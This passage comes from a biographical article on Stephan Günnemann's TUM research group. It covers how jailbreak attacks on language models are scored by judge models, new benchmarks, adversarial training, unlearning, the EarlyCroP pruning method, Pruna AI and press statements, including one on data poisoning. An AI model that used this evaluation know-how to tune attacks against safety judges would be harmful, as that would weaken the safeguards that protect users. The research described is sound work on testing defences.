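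The result shows that a judge labelling an answer harmful is weak evidence that an attack has worked. It does not show that judges are right only half the time in ordinary use, because the test left out all the answers that StrongREJECT had classified as safe, including many plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. The test also could not reveal harmful answers that StrongREJECT had missed, and the four models are older than today's leading ones.

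This matters most for attacks that make many attempts, since researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags even one answer as harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, 10,000 harmless answers will produce about ten false alarms. In one comparison, the attack with the most attempts appeared to be the best, but it came last after the researchers multiplied each success rate by the share of flagged answers that were actually harmful. Weak attacks had similarly distorted the results in the GNN study by making defences look too good.

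The researchers recommend collecting several alarms for each request before calling an attack successful. They also published two test datasets. ReliableBench contains the 41 types of request that judges handled best. Their average accuracy was 70 per cent on these types, compared with 53 or 57 per cent on all types (the paper gives both figures). Some of this gain comes automatically from selecting requests by accuracy, and a test limited to easy cases may miss subtler harms. JudgeStressTest contains 971 answers that at most one judge classified correctly, and is intended for developers who want to build better judges.

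The group also works on making models more robust. Schwinn and Günnemann co-authored a 2024 paper, led by Sophie Xhonneux, on reducing the computation needed for adversarial training of language models. Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks during training so that it learns to withstand them.

Yan Scholten leads work on machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Model collapse is the gradual loss of information in a model that trains on its own output, and researchers usually try to prevent it. Scholten, Xhonneux, Schwinn and Günnemann instead use it for unlearning in their ICLR 2026 paper, *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning for LLMs*.

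### The group today

Besides studying robustness, the group develops models for temporal data, such as series of events at irregular times, and methods for estimating how uncertain a prediction is. It also applies neural networks to molecules. Nicholas Gao and Günnemann, for example, use them to find approximate solutions of the Schrödinger equation, which describes how the electrons in a molecule behave.

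In 2026 the Technical University of Munich's website listed 15 alumni of the group and 26 members besides Günnemann. The alumni include Daniel Zügner, Simon Geisler and Aleksandar Bojchevski, who led much of the work on attacks and certificates. Bojchevski had moved to the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security by the time of the study of GNN defences. The group had nine papers accepted for ICML 2026, one of the main machine learning conferences.

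## Institutes, a company and public statements on AI

Günnemann has taken on four positions besides his professorship at TUM, three in public research and one in a company.

| Position | Held since | Latest confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Director, Munich Data Science Institute (MDSI) | 2022 or earlier | 2025 |
| Director, Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in Reliable AI (relAI) | 2022 | 2024 |
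| Principal investigator, Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) | March 2024 or earlier | October 2026 |
| Co-founder, Pruna AI | 2023 | October 2026 |

### Institutes for reliable AI

MDSI is one of several TUM institutes that connect the university's seven schools and report directly to its management. It began work in 2021 and officially opened in 2023. Its funding comes from the Excellence Initiative, through which the German federal and state governments support selected universities, and from Bavaria's technology programme, the Hightech Agenda. At the opening, TUM said the institute would bring together more than 60 professors. Günnemann heads its board of five directors.

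He described its task as studying the foundations of machine learning and applying the results in areas such as new materials and personalised medicine. The institute gives seed funding to joint projects, trains doctoral students and organises projects in which master's students work with companies. With the university library, it runs a service that helps researchers manage their data. It also houses larger programmes with their own leaders, including one on AI in the design and running of buildings, supported by a €50 million donation from the Nemetschek Innovation Foundation.

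The Munich Data Science Institute argues for reliable AI in *Shaping the Future with Data*, its report on 2021 to 2023, which has a foreword by Günnemann. According to the report, neural networks succeed in practice, but researchers barely understand how they work, so nobody can guarantee that they will keep succeeding. The report therefore calls for mathematical proofs about AI methods. It also lists what current methods lack, including four things Günnemann's own group works on: reliable estimates of uncertainty, robustness, efficiency and ways to learn from graphs.

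The Konrad Zuse School, or relAI, trains master's and doctoral students in this field. TUM runs it with LMU, the other large university in Munich, and the school's business office is at MDSI. In 2022 it was one of three projects out of 18 to win funding from the DAAD, the exchange service that had also supported Günnemann in Pittsburgh. According to LMU's *Reliable knowledge about reliable AI* (2022), the federal research ministry is providing €13.8 million up to 2027. Günnemann became the school's spokesperson and Gitta Kutyniok, a mathematician at LMU, its co-spokesperson.

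When the school opened in July 2023, it had eight master's students and 20 doctoral students. According to TUM (2023), it could take 15 new master's students and 10 new doctoral students a year. Alongside their normal degrees, students take extra courses on safety (for example, a robot must not injure anyone), security against attacks, privacy and responsibility. Their research covers mathematical foundations and three applications: medicine, robotics and decisions made by algorithms.

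The school also has an economic purpose. Günnemann said at the opening that it should attract international talent to Munich and supply experts to the growing AI industry. Its more than 20 partners include Google, Siemens and the insurer Munich Re, as well as Stanford and Princeton. The Munich Data Science Institute argues in its description of the school that doubts about reliability keep companies from using AI. If so, the school's work on reliability also serves its economic purpose.

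MCML is another joint centre of TUM and LMU and one of six national centres for AI research in Germany. It has more than 45 research groups and permanent funding from the federal government and Bavaria. Günnemann leads one of these groups as a principal investigator. Daniel Cremers, another MDSI director, heads the TUM side.

In 2022 TUM gave Günnemann its Heinz Maier-Leibnitz Medal, which the Munich Data Science Institute describes as an award for outstanding scientific, technical or medical services to the university. The medal is separate from the German Research Foundation's Heinz Maier-Leibnitz Prize, a national award for early-career researchers.

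### Removing most of a neural network

The research behind Pruna AI is about making neural networks more efficient. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, and each connection between two neurons has a weight, a number that the network learns. Pruning removes the parts of the network that contribute least, so it needs less memory and computation.

How much this saves depends on what the program removes. If two neighbouring layers have 1,000 neurons each, and every neuron in one is connected to every neuron in the other, the weights form a table of one million numbers. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero. Even if 90 per cent of them are zero, the table stays the same size, and an ordinary graphics chip still processes all of it. Structured pruning removes whole neurons. If a third of the neurons in each layer remain, the table shrinks to 333 × 333,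 or about 111,000 numbers, and the chip has less to process.

Rachwan, Zügner and colleagues (2022), in *Winning the Lottery Ahead of Time*, presented a method called EarlyCroP that can do either. Günnemann was a co-author, as was Bertrand Charpentier, who later founded Pruna AI with him and John Rachwan. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis of 2019, according to which a large untrained network contains small "winning tickets", parts that would learn just as well on their own. The original way to find a ticket was to train the whole network several times and remove more weights after each round, which costs far more than ordinary training. EarlyCroP trains the network only once:

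1. Start training the full network. After each epoch, a complete pass through the training data, measure the squared distance between the current weights and their starting values.
2. Continue until an epoch changes this distance by only a small fraction of the change in the first epoch. To remove 95 per cent of the network, the limit is 5 per cent.
3. Give each weight or neuron a score for its importance to training.
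4. Remove those with the lowest scores and train the rest as usual.

Waiting in step 2 matters because the weights change greatly at first, and a part that looks useless then may turn out to be important. In one test, the team removed 98 per cent of a network after different waiting times. Compared with pruning before training, waiting for one epoch raised the final accuracy by 3 per cent, and waiting for 26 epochs raised it by 11 per cent. Waiting longer than about 30 epochs brought little further improvement.

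The score in step 3 builds on earlier work by Ekdeep Singh Lubana and Robert Dick. The gradient, g, shows how much the network's error changes with each weight. The sum of its squares, called the gradient flow, measures how fast training is reducing the error. A weight is unimportant if removing it would barely change this speed. Its score is

|θ × (Hg)|

where θ is the weight, H is a table of how the gradient changes with the weights, and (Hg) is the entry for that weight when H is multiplied by g.

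An invented network has only two weights, a = 5 and b = 0.5, and the error 0.01(a − 6)² + (b − 1)². The gradient is −0.02 for a and −1 for b, so the gradient flow is 1.00. The scores are 0.002 for a and 1 for b. Setting a to zero raises the gradient flow only to 1.01, while setting b to zero raises it to 4.00. The program therefore removes a, although a is ten times larger than b. Many older methods remove the smallest weights, so they would have removed b.

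To score a whole neuron, the program multiplies the neuron's input by a hypothetical weight of 1, which leaves the input unchanged, and calculates that weight's score.

The main tests used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. These are the results for one network after the removal of about 95 per cent of its weights:

| | Accuracy | Training time (hours) | Memory on the graphics card (GB) | Emissions (g CO₂) |
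|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 91.5% | 0.78 | 2.38 | 83 |
| Neurons removed before training | 87.8% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 35 |
| Neurons removed early (EarlyCroP) | 91.0% | 0.52 | 0.56 | 68 |
| Single weights removed early (EarlyCroP) | 91.1% | 0.74 | 2.86 | 83 |
| Lottery ticket method | 91.5% | 1.94 | 2.51 | 202 |

Removing neurons early lowered accuracy by half a percentage point and cut training time by a third. The memory figures are for the final network, so the first epochs still need a graphics card with enough memory for the full network. Removing individual weights saved almost nothing. Rachwan and colleagues reported emissions reductions of up to 70 per cent, but EarlyCroP reduced emissions by 18 per cent in this comparison and 37 per cent in a similar one with another network.

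The savings were much larger for a network with 829 million weights. The team removed 98.5 per cent of the weights before training, using the computer's main processor because the full network needed more memory than ordinary graphics cards have. The remaining weights fitted on an ordinary card. Training took 0.64 hours instead of 4.6, emissions fell from 634 to 47 grams, and accuracy was 92.5 per cent, compared with 92.4 for the full network.

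However, a network that can lose so much without getting worse was much too large for CIFAR-10, and less can be removed when the task is harder. On two more complex image datasets, removing neurons reduced accuracy more than removing single weights did. Language was the most difficult area, although EarlyCroP still did better there than the other pruning methods until it had removed 89 per cent of the weights.

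### Pruna AI

Günnemann, Charpentier, Rachwan and Rayan Nait Mazi founded Pruna AI in 2023, with offices in Munich and Paris. Nait Mazi is chief executive, Charpentier president and chief scientist, Rachwan chief technology officer and Günnemann chief strategy officer.

The 2022 paper was mainly about making training cheaper. Pruna's software instead compresses models that somebody has already trained, so that they cost less to run. Besides pruning, it uses several other methods:

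- **Quantization** stores each weight less precisely. With 4 bits per weight instead of 16, a model takes up a quarter of the space.
- **Distillation** trains a small model to imitate a large one.
- **Caching** saves intermediate results so that the computer need not calculate them again.
- **Compilation** translates a model into instructions that suit a particular chip.

Without Pruna, developers would have to build each of these methods into their systems separately. Pruna's software lets them combine the methods, then measures how much faster the model runs and how much quality it loses.

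In November 2024 the company announced that it had raised $6.5 million in a seed round, which is a start-up's first large investment. EQT Ventures led the round, joined by Daphni, Motier and Kima. Charpentier and Sinig (2024) stated in *Pruna AI secures $6.5 million to optimize machine learning models* that compression cuts a model's carbon emissions by up to 91 per cent. This is the company's own figure, and the announcement does not specify the model or test behind it.

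On 20 March 2025 Pruna released the core of its software as open source, which means that anyone can use and change it for free. The company earns money from a paid version, Pruna Pro, which has more compression methods, a program that searches for the best combination and tools that repair lost quality. Charpentier, Rachwan and colleagues (2025), in *Pruna AI Open Sources Its AI Optimization Engine*, gave these figures for two well-known families of models:

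| | Speed | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Flux (images) | 4 times faster | 4 times smaller |
| Llama (text) | 3 times faster | 8 times smaller |

These too are the company's own claims. A user gets either the speed or the smaller size, but not necessarily both. The announcement does not report the quality of the compressed models' output. Günnemann is one of the announcement's four named authors.

By 2026, when Charpentier (2026) represented Pruna in the conference talk *20 days of compute vs 7 hours*, the company was also offering its own models for producing and editing images and videos, which customers can run on its servers. The company's interests have thus moved from helping others run their models cheaply towards competing with some of them. In autumn 2026, TUM's *How a Startup is making AI faster and more sustainable* (2026) presented Pruna as a way to keep AI accessible to researchers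 and businesses, particularly in Europe.

Günnemann's research group still works on the same methods. Its page on *Efficient Machine Learning* lists a publication he wrote with Rachwan, Charpentier and Xun Wang. He therefore has a financial interest in one of the subjects he studies at TUM, a public university.

### Statements in the press

In an interview TUM published in 2024, Günnemann said that German and European AI research was excellent but that Germany and Europe were slower to turn it into products. He attributed this partly to investors putting less money into young, risky companies than investors in the United States do. He had co-founded such a company himself, and it raised its seed round that year.

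He saw Europe's strength in fields where reliability matters, such as medicine and autonomous driving. Systems in these fields have to make correct decisions, so they need much more development before they are ready than a language model such as ChatGPT, which people can use even if it makes mistakes. He gave no figures for Europe's lead, and in autonomous driving the American company Waymo was already operating driverless taxis. His argument is a stronger case for the value of reliability research to European industry than for the claim that Europe is ahead.

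In the same interview, he doubted that people always need to understand how an AI system reaches a decision, pointing out that humans often cannot explain their own decisions either. He thought it was enough for a drug designed by an algorithm to have the right properties, but important for doctors to know how an algorithm arrived at a diagnosis.

Researchers can test a drug the same way whoever or whatever designed it, but a doctor often has to act on a diagnosis before anyone can confirm it. The robustness certificates developed by Günnemann's group are similar to drug tests, because they prove that a prediction is robust without explaining the prediction.

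Günnemann also said it was too soon to speak of true intelligence because the methods of the time did not fully cover deductive reasoning and planning. AI has since proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, so his point about deduction is out of date.

In March 2024 he explained pruning on *Forschung aktuell*, a science programme on the national radio station Deutschlandfunk. According to MCML's *Stephan Günnemann on How AI Can Be Made More Efficient and Sustainable* (2024), he presented it as a way to reduce the computing power that language models need and make them more economical. Pruna, then about a year old, was developing products based on these methods. MCML's announcement gives only his academic role, but at a later Pruna event on whether AI can be sustainable, the company introduced him as both its chief strategy officer and a professor.

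In summer 2025 the Bavarian public broadcaster BR interviewed Günnemann about AI agents because the Japanese technology company SoftBank planned to have them take over its programming. He explained that an agent needs a clear goal and can then act on its own, while an assistant such as ChatGPT only provides information. When BR asked whether agents could replace people in law or management, he expected that humans would continue to make the decisions, with agents supporting them, according to the Munich Data Science Institute's *Stephan Günnemann in a BR interview on AI agents*. MCML's *Stephan Günnemann Featured in BR24* (2025) contrasts this with SoftBank's hope that agents would also take over decisions in running companies, but neither account gives his reasons.

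Agents have advanced quickly since then. By December 2026 they often completed programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. The distinction between assistants and agents has also become less clear, because the same models now do both jobs.

This supports SoftBank's expectations for programming but does not refute Günnemann's prediction about law and management. A lawyer or manager is responsible for a decision even if an agent prepared it, so companies have a reason to keep a person in charge. But the more work an agent does before asking for approval, the harder it is for that person to check it, and if they can't judge the result, their approval is only a formality.

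Günnemann returned to his main research subject in August 2026, in an article on data poisoning in the German technology magazine *t3n*. He warned that people could manipulate the data behind AI systems to gain political influence or economic advantages, according to MCML's *Stephan Günnemann Featured in t3n on Data Poisoning and AI Security* (2026). The article discussed product recommendation services, among other examples, and how hard such attacks are to detect. The fake reviews he had studied with Faloutsos a decade earlier show how such an attack can work, since a seller who buys five-star ratings also changes the data from which a shop's recommendation system learns.

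In the TUM interview and the published accounts of the other three statements, Günnemann does not discuss regulation, loss of control over AI or extreme risks.
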